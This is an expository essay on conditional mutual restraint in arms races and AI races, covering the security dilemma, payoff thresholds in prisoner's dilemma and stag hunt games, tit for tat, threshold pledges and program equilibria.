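# Conditional Mutual Restraint in Arms Races and AI Races

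## The security dilemma and the games that describe it

Under conditional mutual restraint, each rival holds back from building a capability that it could build, as long as the others hold back too. Much of arms control works this way. In the Washington naval agreements of 1922, Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its islands in the Pacific. This left each side able to defend its home waters but poorly placed to attack the other's. Governments and companies building advanced artificial intelligence now face a similar choice about whether to hold back if their rivals do.

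Such bargains are rare, even between rivals who would both prefer one, because no authority above states can enforce promises between them. Political scientists call this condition anarchy, meaning the lack of a common government rather than disorder. A government that disarms in the hope that its rival will do the same may be invaded. The theory of why rivals fail to reach such bargains dates from about 1950, and its basic model uses two players and four numbers.

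### Arming for safety

The term "security dilemma" comes from Herz's *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). Groups that live side by side without a higher authority worry about attack, so they acquire power to escape the power of others. This makes the others less secure, so they prepare for the worst too. The cycle can start even if no group wants anything that belongs to another. The British historian Herbert Butterfield described much the same predicament at the same time but was more pessimistic. According to *To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place* (2008), an article on Herz's thought, Butterfield saw no prospect that leaders and diplomats would overcome their mutual suspicion.

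Jervis (1978) gave the fullest early treatment in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, which asks why the problem is severe in some periods and mild in others. He starts with private life, where a householder can put bars on the windows without alarming the neighbours. A state usually can't make itself safer without alarming other states. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a navy could also raid any coast and cut off any colony. When Germany began to build a strong fleet before the First World War, the British Foreign Secretary, Edward Grey, complained that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Jervis thinks Grey was half right. The German navy was aimed at Britain, but the British tended to forget that Germany's colonies and trade were already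 vulnerable to the Royal Navy.

The security dilemma gets worse when a government knows that its own weapons are for defence and assumes that its rival knows this too. If the rival then objects or arms, the government concludes that the rival must have something to hide. Jervis quotes a 1949 Senate hearing on the treaty that created NATO, in which Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that any nation claiming to be the treaty's target should recall the proverb that the guilty flee when no man pursues. Senator Tom Connally compared the treaty to a law against burglary. Neither man considered that the Soviet government might object simply because it was afraid.

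Jervis called the resulting process the spiral model, in which two states that want only security frighten each other into competition. In the competing deterrence model, the rival really is aggressive and takes restraint for weakness. The two models imply opposite policies. Glaser (2024) writes in *Fear Factor* that the standard prescription against a greedy state is to strengthen one's military advantages, communicate resolve and weaken the adversary. The same measures make a state that is arming out of fear more afraid.

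Leaders can err in either direction. In the 1930s, British governments treated Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances, partly because they had come to see the First World War as an avoidable blunder. Jervis judges that this policy was well designed for a Germany content with the status quo, but that it helped to destroy Europe. So a government can understand the security dilemma and still not know which situation it is in. The two models can also apply to the same state. In *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, Glaser (1997) uses "greedy" for states with motives to expand beyond security, and points out that a greedy state may also be insecure. Threats may then restrain its greed while making it more afraid.

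### Four payoffs

Game theory makes the difference between the two models exact. Each of two players chooses either to hold back or to race, which gives four possible results for each player:

- T, when it alone advances
- C, when both hold back
- R, when both race
- S, when it alone holds back

A British army memorandum of 1903, which Jervis reproduces, shows officials thinking in these terms about building railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built, it gained an advantage (T). If only Russia built, Russia gained one (S, from London's side). If both built, the advantages cancelled out and both had spent a good deal of money (R). The memorandum concluded in favour of building and did not mention the possibility that neither side would build (C).

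The table below uses T = 3.2, C = 2.5, R = 1.0 and S = 0.6. These values are invented and measure only how much a player prefers one result to another. Each cell lists A's payoff first.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| A races | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

We can predict what rational players will do by finding a Nash equilibrium, which Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, defines as a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other. Neither player can then gain by changing its own choice alone. If B holds back, A gets 2.5 by holding back and 3.2 by racing. If B races, A gets 0.6 by holding back and 1.0 by racing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 1.0 each, although each would have got 2.5 if both had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the game in which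 each player ranks the outcomes T, C, R, S from best to worst.

The Cold War is a natural example of a prisoner's dilemma, but the reason given in lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare is slightly off. According to the slides, the United States and the Soviet Union kept building weapons because neither could be sure that the other had stopped. In a prisoner's dilemma, A would do better by racing even if it knew that B had stopped, since that is how it gets 3.2, although repeated play can change this. A race that continues only because each side is unsure of the other is a different game.

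Lowering T from 3.2 to 2.2 and leaving everything else unchanged produces that game. Advancing alone is now worth less than mutual restraint, perhaps because the weapon is dangerous to its owner or because there is little to gain from the rival's weakness. The order becomes C, T, R, S, and the game is a stag hunt, named after a story of Rousseau's. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch a stag. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers stag to rabbit, but a hunter who expects the others to leave should leave too.

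The stag hunt has two Nash equilibria in which neither player randomizes: both hold back, or both race. A does better by holding back if B holds back (2.5 against 2.2) and by racing if B races (1.0 against 0.6). Either outcome sustains itself once reached, and which one the players reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

### How much confidence restraint requires

Let p be the probability, in A's judgement, that B will hold back. By holding back A can expect

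pC + (1 − p)S

and by racing

pT + (1 − p)R.

Holding back is at least as good as racing when p(C − T) ≥ (1 − p)(R − S), which rearranges to

p ≥ (R − S) / [(R − S) + (C − T)].

Here R − S is what a player loses by holding back when the other races, and C − T is what it loses by racing when the other holds back. With the stag-hunt numbers, the threshold is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.3), or about 57%.

Suppose each side thinks the other is as likely to hold back as to race. Holding back is then worth 1.55 on average and racing 1.60, so both race and each ends up with 1.0. They race out of fear alone, since each prefers mutual restraint to every other result, including its own victory. Afterwards, each side can cite the other's racing as proof that its fear was justified.

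Jervis lists other reasons a hunter might distrust even a companion who plainly prefers stag: the companion may not understand the situation, may be unable to resist a passing rabbit, or may suspect another member of the party. Voicing any of these doubts makes the other hunters more suspicious too.

The formula also quantifies Jervis's account of what makes cooperation more likely. Each row below changes one payoff in the stag hunt and leaves the other three unchanged.

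| Change | Confidence needed |
|---|---|
| None (T = 2.2, C = 2.5, R = 1.0, S = 0.6) | 57% |
| Being exploited hurts less: S rises to 0.9 | 25% |
| Mutual restraint pays more: C rises to 3.0 | 33% |
| Advancing alone pays less: T falls to 1.5 | 29% |
| A mutual race costs more: R falls to 0.7 | 25% |

Jervis considers the harm a state would suffer if exploited to be the strongest driver of the security dilemma. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does. American officials who opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb believed that the United States had enough of a margin to be safe even if the Soviet Union pulled ahead, while those who favoured one thought that a Soviet lead would make catastrophe all but certain. The same reasoning led some American analysts around 1960 to the counterintuitive conclusion that both countries would benefit if the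 Soviet Union protected its missiles better, because a less vulnerable Soviet Union would have less cause to race.

Making a mutual race more painful helps only up to a point. If T returns to its original value of 3.2 and R falls to 0.3, below S, the game becomes Chicken. Racing together is now the worst result, and the best reply to a racing rival is to give way. Each side therefore gains by convincing the other that it will race no matter what, and can use the threat of a mutual race as a bargaining tool.

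The analysis so far takes the payoffs as known. A decade later, Jervis (1988), in *Realism, Game Theory, and Cooperation*, criticised the literature on these games for doing the same without asking how often real situations are prisoner's dilemmas or how preferences form and change. The criticism is fair, because whether T is 3.2 or 2.2 in a given rivalry decides whether reassurance can work in a single round, and game theory does not supply that value.

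### Why innocent arming destroys confidence

If A arms and B matches it, A has wasted its money, but that doesn't explain why A would be less safe than before it began. Glaser notes that Jervis's explanation shows only why A is worse off than it was just after its own build-up. He also finds that Jervis doesn't really explain how rational states could spiral, because leaders who are unsure about a rival's motives have no reason to become more hostile unless they learn something new.

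Part of Glaser's repair, which draws on formal work by Andrew Kydd, is that arming conveys information about motives, but that information can mislead. Suppose A's leaders think there is a 20% chance that B is greedy. They expect a greedy B to arm every year and a peaceful B to arm only when it feels threatened, which they take to be half of all years. If B arms, the probability that it is greedy rises by Bayes' rule to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or 33%. If B arms again the next year, the probability rises to 50%.

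Now A must decide whether to race for some new weapon, expecting a peaceful B to hold back and a greedy B to race. A's confidence that B will hold back has fallen from 80% to 67% to 50%, below the 57% A needs to hold back itself. B may have armed out of fear in both years. If so, two rounds of defensive arming have led A to race when it would otherwise have held back, even though neither side reasoned badly.

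The damage depends on how well A understands B's fears. If A's leaders had realised that a peaceful B would feel threatened every year, they would have learned nothing from B's arming, and their estimate would have stayed at 20%. A spiral can start as soon as A thinks B might feel safe, because a B that felt safe would have no innocent reason to arm. The failure of empathy that Jervis found in Acheson and Connally is an extreme case, because the Americans were certain that the other side had nothing to fear.

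Glaser argues that a state's firm belief that its rival is greedy can change the state's own payoffs as well as lower its confidence in the rival. A state that wants only security will value getting ahead of a greedy neighbour, because a stronger position protects it later, so T rises above C. This turns the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, though the state's ultimate goal is the same. Glaser reports that some of his game-theorist colleagues dislike this formulation because they think payoffs should not vary with the type of opponent, and he agrees that a proper version would need a game of several periods.

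### Attack, defence and four possible worlds

Jervis's most influential argument was that the severity of the security dilemma depends on two physical circumstances: whether attack or defence has the advantage, and whether an observer can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones.

Attack has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. One measure of this is how much a state must spend to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces for attack. Suppose A adds 100 units of forces, and each side can restore its security by adding half as many units as its rival just added. B adds 50, A adds 25, and so on, and the total never exceeds 200 units. If each response must instead be 1.2 times the size of the previous addition, the total grows without limit. The other measure is whether existing forces give an advantage to the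 side that strikes first. If they do, a crisis can turn into a war that neither side planned, because each has to worry that waiting will be fatal.

Being able to tell defensive weapons from offensive ones matters for another reason. If a state can protect itself with weapons that are useless for invasion, peaceful states can recognise one another by what they buy. They also get warning of an attack, because an aggressor must first build offensive weapons. And the obvious treaty for them to sign is a ban on those weapons.

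Sceptics have long doubted that anyone can distinguish offensive weapons from defensive ones. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish delegate to the disarmament talks between the wars, said that a weapon is offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". Jervis concedes that many weapons serve both purposes. Tanks broke through the French lines in 1940, but French tanks, properly used, could have stopped them. Anti-aircraft missiles look purely defensive, but Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them. Even an aggressor like Hitler built forts. Still, Jervis thinks some cases are clear enough. Fixed fortifications cannot occupy anyone's territory, and weapons that depend on surprise are nearly always for attack. The useful test is whether a weapon is better suited to attack or defence.

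Combining the two variables gives four worlds. Jervis illustrates each with nuclear forces, where the distinction between offence and defence is counterintuitive. No state could defend its cities against a nuclear attack, so safety came from being able to retaliate. Weapons that can survive a first strike therefore count as defensive, and those that can destroy the other side's missiles count as offensive.

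| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Observers cannot tell the two apart | Doubly dangerous. Example: vulnerable land-based missiles that each carry several separately aimed warheads | A security dilemma, but a manageable one. Example: well-protected land-based missiles with one warhead each |
| Observers can tell the two apart | No security dilemma, but aggression remains possible. Example: missile submarines in a world where submarine hunting works very well | Doubly stable. Example: missile submarines that the other side cannot find |

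The number of warheads per missile affects whether a first strike helps the attacker. With one warhead per missile, an attacker uses up more than one of its own missiles for every protected missile it destroys, so a first strike leaves it worse off. If each missile carries several accurate warheads, one missile may destroy several of the enemy's, provided that it is launched first. Submarines are different because one side's submarine missiles are not the main threat to the other side's submarines, so each side can build as many as it likes without forcing a response. A state that wants to threaten submarines has to invest separately in hunting them, which a peaceful state can forgo, though Jervis admits that navies also hunt submarines to protect shipping.

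In the stag hunt, the balance between attack and defence mostly affects the payoffs. If strong defences raise S to 0.9, a player needs only 25% confidence that the other will hold back in order to do the same. If attack is so easy that S drops to 0 and T rises to 2.4, the player needs 91% confidence. Being able to tell offensive weapons from defensive ones affects p, the player's confidence, because it gives each side better evidence about the other.

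What leaders believe about the balance can matter more than the balance itself. Before 1914 European governments had concluded from Bismarck's quick and easy victories that attack wins wars. They armed heavily, and in the final crisis each felt pressure to mobilise before its enemies did. The war proved them wrong, because trenches and machine guns favoured defenders. Jervis argues that Europe would have been in the doubly stable world if its leaders had understood their own technology, but that they behaved as if they lived in the doubly dangerous one. This is good evidence that beliefs drive races. It also suggests that the theory is hard to use in advance, since the people with the most at stake misjudged the balance.

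### If nobody can be sure of a rival's intentions

Offensive realists, a school of international relations theorists whose best-known member is John Mearsheimer, reject the hopeful part of this account and argue that states cannot escape the security dilemma. In their view, a state can never be certain of another's intentions and a mistake could be fatal, so a prudent state gains as much power as it can whenever it can. They also doubt that the balance between attack and defence means much, because most weapons serve both purposes and leaders in the same period disagree about which one technology favours.

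Few people dispute the premise about uncertainty. Booth and Wheeler, in *Rethinking the Security Dilemma*, treat uncertainty as a feature of all human relations, and especially of international politics. Glaser objects to assuming the worst because of it. He argues that not knowing a rival's motives is no reason to think they are more likely to be bad, and that a state that plans for the worst will adopt overly competitive policies that provoke the rival.

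In the stag hunt, such planning can leave both players worse off. A player that is 80% confident its rival will hold back can expect 2.12 from holding back and 1.96 from racing. If it treats p as zero anyway, it races, and if its rival reasons the same way, both get 1.0.

Glaser seems right about the logic, though he doesn't show that confidence will be high enough in any particular case. The threshold depends on how bad S is. If being caught out means conquest, and S is −5 instead of 0.6, the threshold rises to 95%, and it isn't paranoid for a government to refuse to risk its existence on 90% confidence. The offensive realist's advice is reasonable in that case, but much less so for a country behind an ocean or with missiles that can survive a first strike.

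Randall Schweller raises a related objection, that where a greedy state exists, the problem is greed rather than a security dilemma. Glaser disagrees, and the example of the arming neighbour supports him. A's leaders thought B might be greedy, and although B was in fact peaceful, the two states frightened each other.

Uncertainty about a rival's future motives is harder to resolve. A state that understood its rival's motives perfectly today would still know little about the government that will hold power in ten years, and Jervis observed that leaders cannot bind their successors. Glaser accepts that no one can eliminate this uncertainty. Even two peaceful governments that trust each other completely must therefore consider whether their agreement would hold if a greedier government replaced one of them.

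## What a conditional promise to hold back consists of

If an agreement has to survive a change of government, the parties can't leave its terms to goodwill. They have to settle who must hold back, from what and for how long, what evidence each will use to judge the other's compliance, and what follows a breach. Two states might agree, for example, that neither will flight-test missiles with a range above 1,000 kilometres for ten years, that each may watch the other's test sites by satellite, and that if either tests such a missile, the other may start testing the next day.

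A breach is hard to define because a party can cross the limit in small steps. The American economist Thomas Schelling, who developed much of the theory of promises and threats during the Cold War, compared the problem to keeping a child out of the water. The child sits on the bank and dips his feet in, then stands up, then wades, and no single step seems worth a quarrel. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling calls these "salami tactics" and notes that small violations of a truce can grow in the same way. In the missile example, one state might test at 1,005 kilometres and blame a faulty engine, then do the same at 1,050.

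Schelling (1980) argues in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, that some agreements work only if the parties define them in terms that someone can check objectively. Myerson (2018), in *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence*, is more cautious about precise wording. If a government states its conditions too starkly, a rival may find an unforeseen way to satisfy them that does as much harm as the conduct the government wanted to prevent. Myerson would rather state general principles and let neutral countries judge whether each side has honoured them, since an adversary can't be expected to give an honest verdict in public. Objective terms suit a ban on something countable, such as missile tests, but a ban on "destabilising research" would need neutral judges whom both sides accept.

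### Why a threat needs a promise

Conditional restraint differs from unilateral restraint, in which A holds back for its own reasons and asks for nothing in return. If A also promises to keep holding back whatever B does, that is an unconditional pledge. If A says only that it will race when B races, and gives B no reason to expect better treatment if it holds back, that is a bare threat. The table shows B's expected payoff in each case, using the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section (T = 3.2, C = 2.5, R = 1.0, S = 0.6) and assuming that B moves first and believes A.

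| What B expects of A | B gets by holding back | B gets by racing |
|---|---|---|
| A will hold back whatever B does (unconditional pledge) | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| A will race if B races, and probably in any case (bare threat, taking "probably" as certain) | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| A will do whatever B does (conditional restraint) | 2.5 | 1.0 |

Only the conditional promise gives B a reason to hold back. In the stag hunt, where T is 2.2, an unconditional promise would also work, because B would rather join A in holding back than exploit A's restraint. A unilateral promise can also make sense when the rival is desperate. Schelling imagines a country about to acquire an unbeatable weapon for surprise attack. The country may want to renounce the weapon, if it can do so believably, because its enemy may otherwise strike before the weapon is ready.

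The bare threat fails because it leaves B no better off for complying. "One more step and I shoot" deters only if the other person believes that he won't be shot if he stops. Schelling sometimes relied on the vague threat of his own anger to make one of his children behave, but the threat failed when another child pointed out that "Daddy's mad already." Likewise, a government that expects an attack whatever it does has more reason to attack first. Schelling's *The Diplomacy of Violence* gives the general rule that the victim must know both what conduct will bring on the pain and what conduct will avert it.

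In Myerson's formula, the deterrent value of a threat is proportional to the probability that A carries it out if B misbehaves, minus the probability that A carries it out even if B behaves. With the payoffs above, if B is certain that A will reward restraint with restraint, a 32% chance of retaliation is enough to stop B from racing. If B thinks there is a 50% chance that A will race even if B holds back, the chance of retaliation has to be 75%. If B puts the chance that A will race anyway at 80%, even certain retaliation won't stop B.

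### Which half is hard to believe

Schelling reserves the word "threat" for an announcement that the speaker will do something they would rather not do when the time comes, such as shooting a trespasser. Saying that they will call the police is a "warning", because everyone can see that they would want to. In the prisoner's dilemma, A's statement "if you race, I will race" is therefore only a warning. Once B is racing, A does better by racing too, so B has no reason to doubt the statement.

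"If you hold back, I will hold back" is the half that needs support. Once B has held back, A gets 3.2 by breaking its word and 2.5 by keeping it. B should believe the promise only if A would lose more than 0.7 in some other way by breaking it, for example through a fine or the loss of later agreements. In the stag hunt, both halves are clearly in A's interest, and A only has to convince B that the game is a stag hunt. In Chicken, both halves are doubtful, because A would also rather give way than join a ruinous race.

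So a government in a prisoner's dilemma has more to gain from making its assurances believable than from sounding tough. According to Myerson, domestic politics pushes leaders to sound tough anyway, because voters readily see why a country must carry out its threats but tend to regard leaders as weak when they assure an adversary that restraint will bring restraint in return. He adds that the strongest countries have the most trouble making their assurances believable, because others doubt that they would refrain from taking advantage of their strength. A weak state may instead have trouble persuading others that it would fight.

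Keeping a promise also takes more sacrifice than making a threat. Schelling observes that a threat is a burden to its maker when it fails, and a promise is a burden when it succeeds. If A's threat keeps B from racing, A never has to act on it, but if A's promise does, A has to forgo the extra 0.7 in this round and in every later one.

Someone has to penalize anyone who breaks the promise. Schelling argues that enforcement requires an authority that can punish and a way to tell when punishment is due. Rival states have no such authority over them, and some breaches can't be detected. An injured state can count only on the punishment it can inflict itself, by denouncing the agreement and resuming the race. Whether that is enough depends on how much the parties care about the future.

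### How much the future must count

Schelling notes that trust often comes simply from the continuity of a relationship. Each party can see that it would gain less by cheating once than it would lose in later agreements. Game theorists formalize this by modeling two players who meet repeatedly.

Let w be the weight that a player puts on the next round compared with the present one. It combines patience with the chance that a next round will happen. A government that values next year's benefits at 90% of this year's, and thinks there is an even chance that the rivalry will continue in its present form, has a w of 0.45. Suppose each player holds back until the other races, and then races for ever. A player that keeps its promise gets C in every round, which is worth

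C + wC + w²C + … = C / (1 − w).

A player that breaks it gets T once and R in every later round, which is worth

T + wR / (1 − w).

Keeping the promise is at least as good when C ≥ (1 − w)T + wR, which rearranges to

w ≥ (T − C) / (T − R).

With the example payoffs this is 0.7 / 2.2, or about 0.32. A player that breaches gains 0.7 once and then loses 1.5 in every later round. Two players who would race if they met only once can therefore hold back indefinitely if each values the next round at least about a third as much as the current one. They can also race indefinitely, since racing is still the best reply to a rival that always races.

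A required weight of a third is low, but the calculation rests on assumptions that may not hold. The first is that each player sees a breach as soon as it happens. If the cheater goes undetected for two rounds instead of one, it collects T twice, and w² rather than w has to reach 0.32, which raises the required weight to 0.56. If the cheater has five rounds before the other side responds, the required weight is 0.80.

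A conditional promise also requires a next round, in which a player can retaliate if the other races. If both players know which round is the last, neither has anything to lose by racing in it. They then have no future restraint to protect in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. A breakout that settles the rivalry for good has the same effect, because the victim has no later round in which to retaliate.

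Finally, retaliation has to push the cheater's payoff below R. If cheating gives it a lasting lead, so that it gets 2.0 instead of 1.0 in every later round, the weight it must put on future rounds to hold back rises from 0.32 to 0.58. If the lead is worth 2.5 or more per round, no amount of concern for the future will make it hold back.

The threat to race forever is also weak, because both sides would gain by starting afresh after a breach, and a cheater who expects the victim to see this has little to fear. A milder policy is tit for tat, which holds back in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Under tit for tat, a cheater can restore mutual restraint by holding back while the other side races for one round. The cheater gains 0.7 from the breach and loses 1.9 in the next round, so holding back is the better policy when w is at least 0.7 / 1.9, or about 0.37.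 This milder punishment works only if the players care slightly more about the future, but it lets both sides return to holding back.

### Tit for tat in practice

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod tested such policies by inviting people to submit computer programs that would play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another. The first tournament drew 14 entries, and the winner was tit for tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport. *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) reports a second tournament, in which the 62 entrants could study the first results, and tit for tat won again. This time the players did not know how long each match would last, so no program could wait until the final round to cheat.

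Axelrod attributed the result to a few traits. Tit for tat never raced first, it answered a breach at once, and it returned to restraint as soon as its opponent did. It was also simple enough for other programs to infer its rule. It did not rely on outscoring its opponent, which it can never do, and won by scoring fairly well against nearly every program.

Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving Fortran programs working and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat, the original winner, won 63% of the repetitions. A program by Otto Borufsen won most of the rest. It behaves much like tit for tat but can escape from cycles of retaliation and stops cooperating with opponents that seem to play at random. Axelrod ran his tournament only once, so Borufsen's program might have won with different luck.

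The competition suited tit for tat in other ways too. Many entrants knew that it had won before and designed their programs to cooperate with it, and on average the programs held back 75% of the time. When Knight and colleagues added 209 newer programs to the field, the best original entry, again Borufsen's, came only 16th out of 272. Most of the programs ranked above it had been trained automatically, and they appear to have done well partly by exploiting weaker opponents.

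The future also counted for far more in the tournament than it does in many rivalries. With Axelrod's payoffs of T = 5, C = 3, R = 1 and S = 0, tit for tat can sustain restraint if w is at least 0.67. He drew match lengths from a distribution in which each move had a 0.35% chance of being the last, so w was more than 0.99. The tournament is good evidence about how to behave when a relationship will almost certainly continue, but it doesn't show that reciprocity would work between rivals who expect one of them to win within a few years.

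### When somebody makes a mistake

Tit for tat has a more practical weakness. Suppose two players who both use it have been holding back, and A races once by accident. In the next round, B races in reply, while A copies B's earlier restraint and holds back. They then swap roles every round, each averaging 1.9 per round instead of 2.5, until another mistake leads both to hold back again or both to race. Over a long enough period, the two players spend a quarter of their time in each of the four outcomes and average about 1.8, however rare the mistakes are.

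A policy of racing forever after a breach does even worse. If each player makes a mistake in 1% of rounds, mutual restraint lasts about 50 rounds on average and then never resumes.

Knight and colleagues reran the original tournament with a 1% chance that each move would be switched to its opposite. The average rate of holding back fell from 75% to 65%, and the rankings changed a good deal. Borufsen's program, which had a way of ending feuds, dropped to tenth but finished ahead of tit for tat. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison is a little unfair, because the entrants would probably have written more forgiving programs if they had known about the errors.

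At least two versions of tit for tat recover better from errors. The generous version sometimes overlooks a breach. The contrite version accepts punishment for its own mistake without hitting back, which ends the feud after one round of retaliation. *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* finds that generosity is very effective against players who have not adapted to errors, and that contrition restores cooperation faster among players who have. The paper deals with errors in carrying out a decision, where the side that slipped can know that it did. Contrition helps less after a false alarm in monitoring, because the accused side has done nothing wrong and may see the punishment as an unprovoked attack.

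With the example payoffs, if one side overlooks more than about 63% of breaches, cheating is profitable even for an opponent that cares about the next round as much as the present one. The less the opponent cares about the future, the fewer breaches the first side can overlook before cheating becomes profitable.

### Who goes first

Tit for tat works partly because it begins by holding back. A government that says "I will if you will" leaves its first move unspecified. If both sides make the same offer, each can sincerely wait for the other, and both can keep racing without breaking their word. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) points out that when two players in a prisoner's dilemma each commit to match the other's move, their commitments are satisfied whether both hold back or both race. If one player commits to match and the other commits to do the opposite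 of the first player's move, no outcome satisfies both commitments.

Schelling shows how strong the reluctance to go first can be. A man with a gun and six bullets is robbing twenty people. They could easily overpower him if they were willing to lose six people. But if he announces that he will shoot whoever moves first, nobody moves unless they find a way to move together.

With only two parties, settling who moves first can be enough. Schelling notes that in a prisoner's dilemma, the player who moves second must be the one able to make a binding promise. Suppose B can bind itself and A can't. A goes first, knowing that B will hold back if A does, so A gets 2.5 by holding back and 1.0 by racing. If B went first, it would have to rely on a promise that A couldn't make binding. The parties can also split one large concession into many small ones, so that whoever goes first risks little at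 each step and either can stop if the other does.

### Pledges that take effect only if enough parties sign

Settling the order is harder with more than two parties, but a threshold pledge makes it unnecessary. Each party signs a promise to hold back that takes effect only if a stated number of parties sign. Until then, signers remain free to race. Economists call this an assurance contract, and many crowdfunding campaigns use one by charging backers only if the campaign reaches its target.

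In a simplified example with five parties, a party gets C if all five hold back, R if all five race, T if it races while the other four hold back, and S if it holds back while any other party races. Parties that don't sign will race, and everyone races if the pledge doesn't take effect. The table gives one party's payoff, depending on how many of the other four sign.

| Others who sign | Threshold of five: sign | Threshold of five: stay out | Threshold of four: sign | Threshold of four: stay out |
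|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 2.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| Three | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Two or fewer | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

With a threshold of five, signing is never worse than staying out, and it is better if the other four sign. Game theorists call such a choice weakly dominant. A party doesn't have to trust the others to sign, because its signature has no effect unless they all do.

Lowering the threshold to four prevents one stubborn party from blocking the pledge, but it also gives every party a reason to stay out. If the other four sign, a party that stays out advances alone and receives 3.2 instead of 2.5. If only three others sign, a party that signs brings the pledge into force while the fifth keeps racing, and the signer receives 0.6. With these payoffs, staying out is weakly dominant, and the pledge collapses.

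The result is less bleak if one racer does little harm. Suppose the four who hold back still get 1.8 each. A party then has good reason to be the fourth to sign, since the alternative is a general race worth 1.0. But all five would prefer to be the one who doesn't sign, so each may delay, hoping the other four will sign.

Requiring unanimity lets any party block the agreement, including one that wants the race or one that merely wants to be paid for its signature. The designers of a pledge can limit this problem by requiring signatures only from the parties whose racing would ruin restraint for the rest, but they then have to know which parties those are.

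Signing may also do a party some small harm, such as criticism at home, and then it is no longer safe in every case. But the harm outweighs the potential gain of 1.5 only if it is large or the other four are very unlikely to all sign. If the harm is 0.05, a party should still sign as long as it sees more than about a 3% chance that the other four will all do so.

A threshold pledge solves the problem of who goes first, but it does not stop cheating afterwards. Once all five have signed, each can still raise its payoff from 2.5 to 3.2 by racing in secret. The parties need a court that can punish a breach, or they must rely on one another to retaliate. If all of them respond to a breach by racing for ever, the condition is the same as for two players, with a required weight of 0.32 and the same assumptions about detection, future rounds and retaliation.

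### Commitments that depend on other commitments

Another solution lets each party's commitment depend directly on what the other has committed to do. In a program game, each player submits a computer program to choose for it, and each program can read the other's code. The simplest cooperative program, according to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), holds back if the other program is identical to itself and races otherwise.

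If both players submit this program, they get 2.5 each. If one player submits anything else, the programs differ, so its opponent races and the player that switched gets at most 1.0. Neither player can gain by changing only its own program, so restraint is a Nash equilibrium even though the players meet only once. R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard showed this in the 1980s, and in 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz generalized the idea as program equilibrium.

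Neither program has to go first, because each reads the other's instructions rather than waiting to see its move. But requiring an exact copy makes the arrangement brittle. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of two programs that follow the same rule but are written in different programming languages. Their code differs, so both race. The proposed alternative is a program that searches for a mathematical proof that the other will hold back, and holds back if it finds one. A version of Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, shows that two such programs can find the proofs they need if they can search through long enough ones, even though each program seems to have to wait for the other.

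Kalai and colleagues treat the question more generally, using what they call commitment devices. A commitment device is anything that chooses a player's move after seeing which device the other player has chosen, such as a program, a contract, or an agent with fixed instructions. Their example is a divorce. Each spouse can hire a flexible lawyer, who cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else, or a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive. Either spouse can also go without a lawyer and choose how to behave. Cooperating here corresponds to holding back. With the example's payoffs, one spouse's results are as follows.

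| One spouse's choice | Other hires flexible lawyer | Other hires tough lawyer | Other cooperates, no lawyer | Other is aggressive, no lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible lawyer | 2.5 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| Tough lawyer | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| Cooperate, no lawyer | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Be aggressive, no lawyer | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Hiring the flexible lawyer is weakly dominant for both spouses, as signing was in the unanimous pledge. This result depends on the flexible lawyer being tough on a spouse who cooperates without one, though that may seem unattractive. If the flexible lawyer cooperated with that spouse too, a tough lawyer would do better in the third column, and the flexible lawyer would no longer be the best choice in every case.

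"I will if you will" is not circular here because each lawyer responds to the other lawyer's type, which is already fixed, and not to what that lawyer is about to do. Kalai and colleagues give a similar example with shops. If two shops each advertise that they will undercut the other's selling price by $50, no pair of prices can satisfy both advertisements. If each instead promises to match the price the other has printed in the newspaper, both selling prices are well defined.

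In their commitment folk theorem, Kalai and colleagues construct, for any two-player game, a set of voluntary commitment devices that can support any feasible average result in which each player gets at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent. In the example prisoner's dilemma, that minimum is 1.0, so the devices can support mutual restraint at 2.5 each. They can also support a lottery in which A usually races while B holds back, giving A about 3.05 on average and B only 1.0. Conditional commitments can therefore stabilize a very lopsided bargain as well as a good one, and the parties still have to agree on which they want.

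A party with private information may be unwilling to reveal it before the other side reveals its own. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* extends the approach to devices that disclose information only under stated conditions. In some of its examples, these devices make an efficient outcome possible where unconditional disclosure would not.

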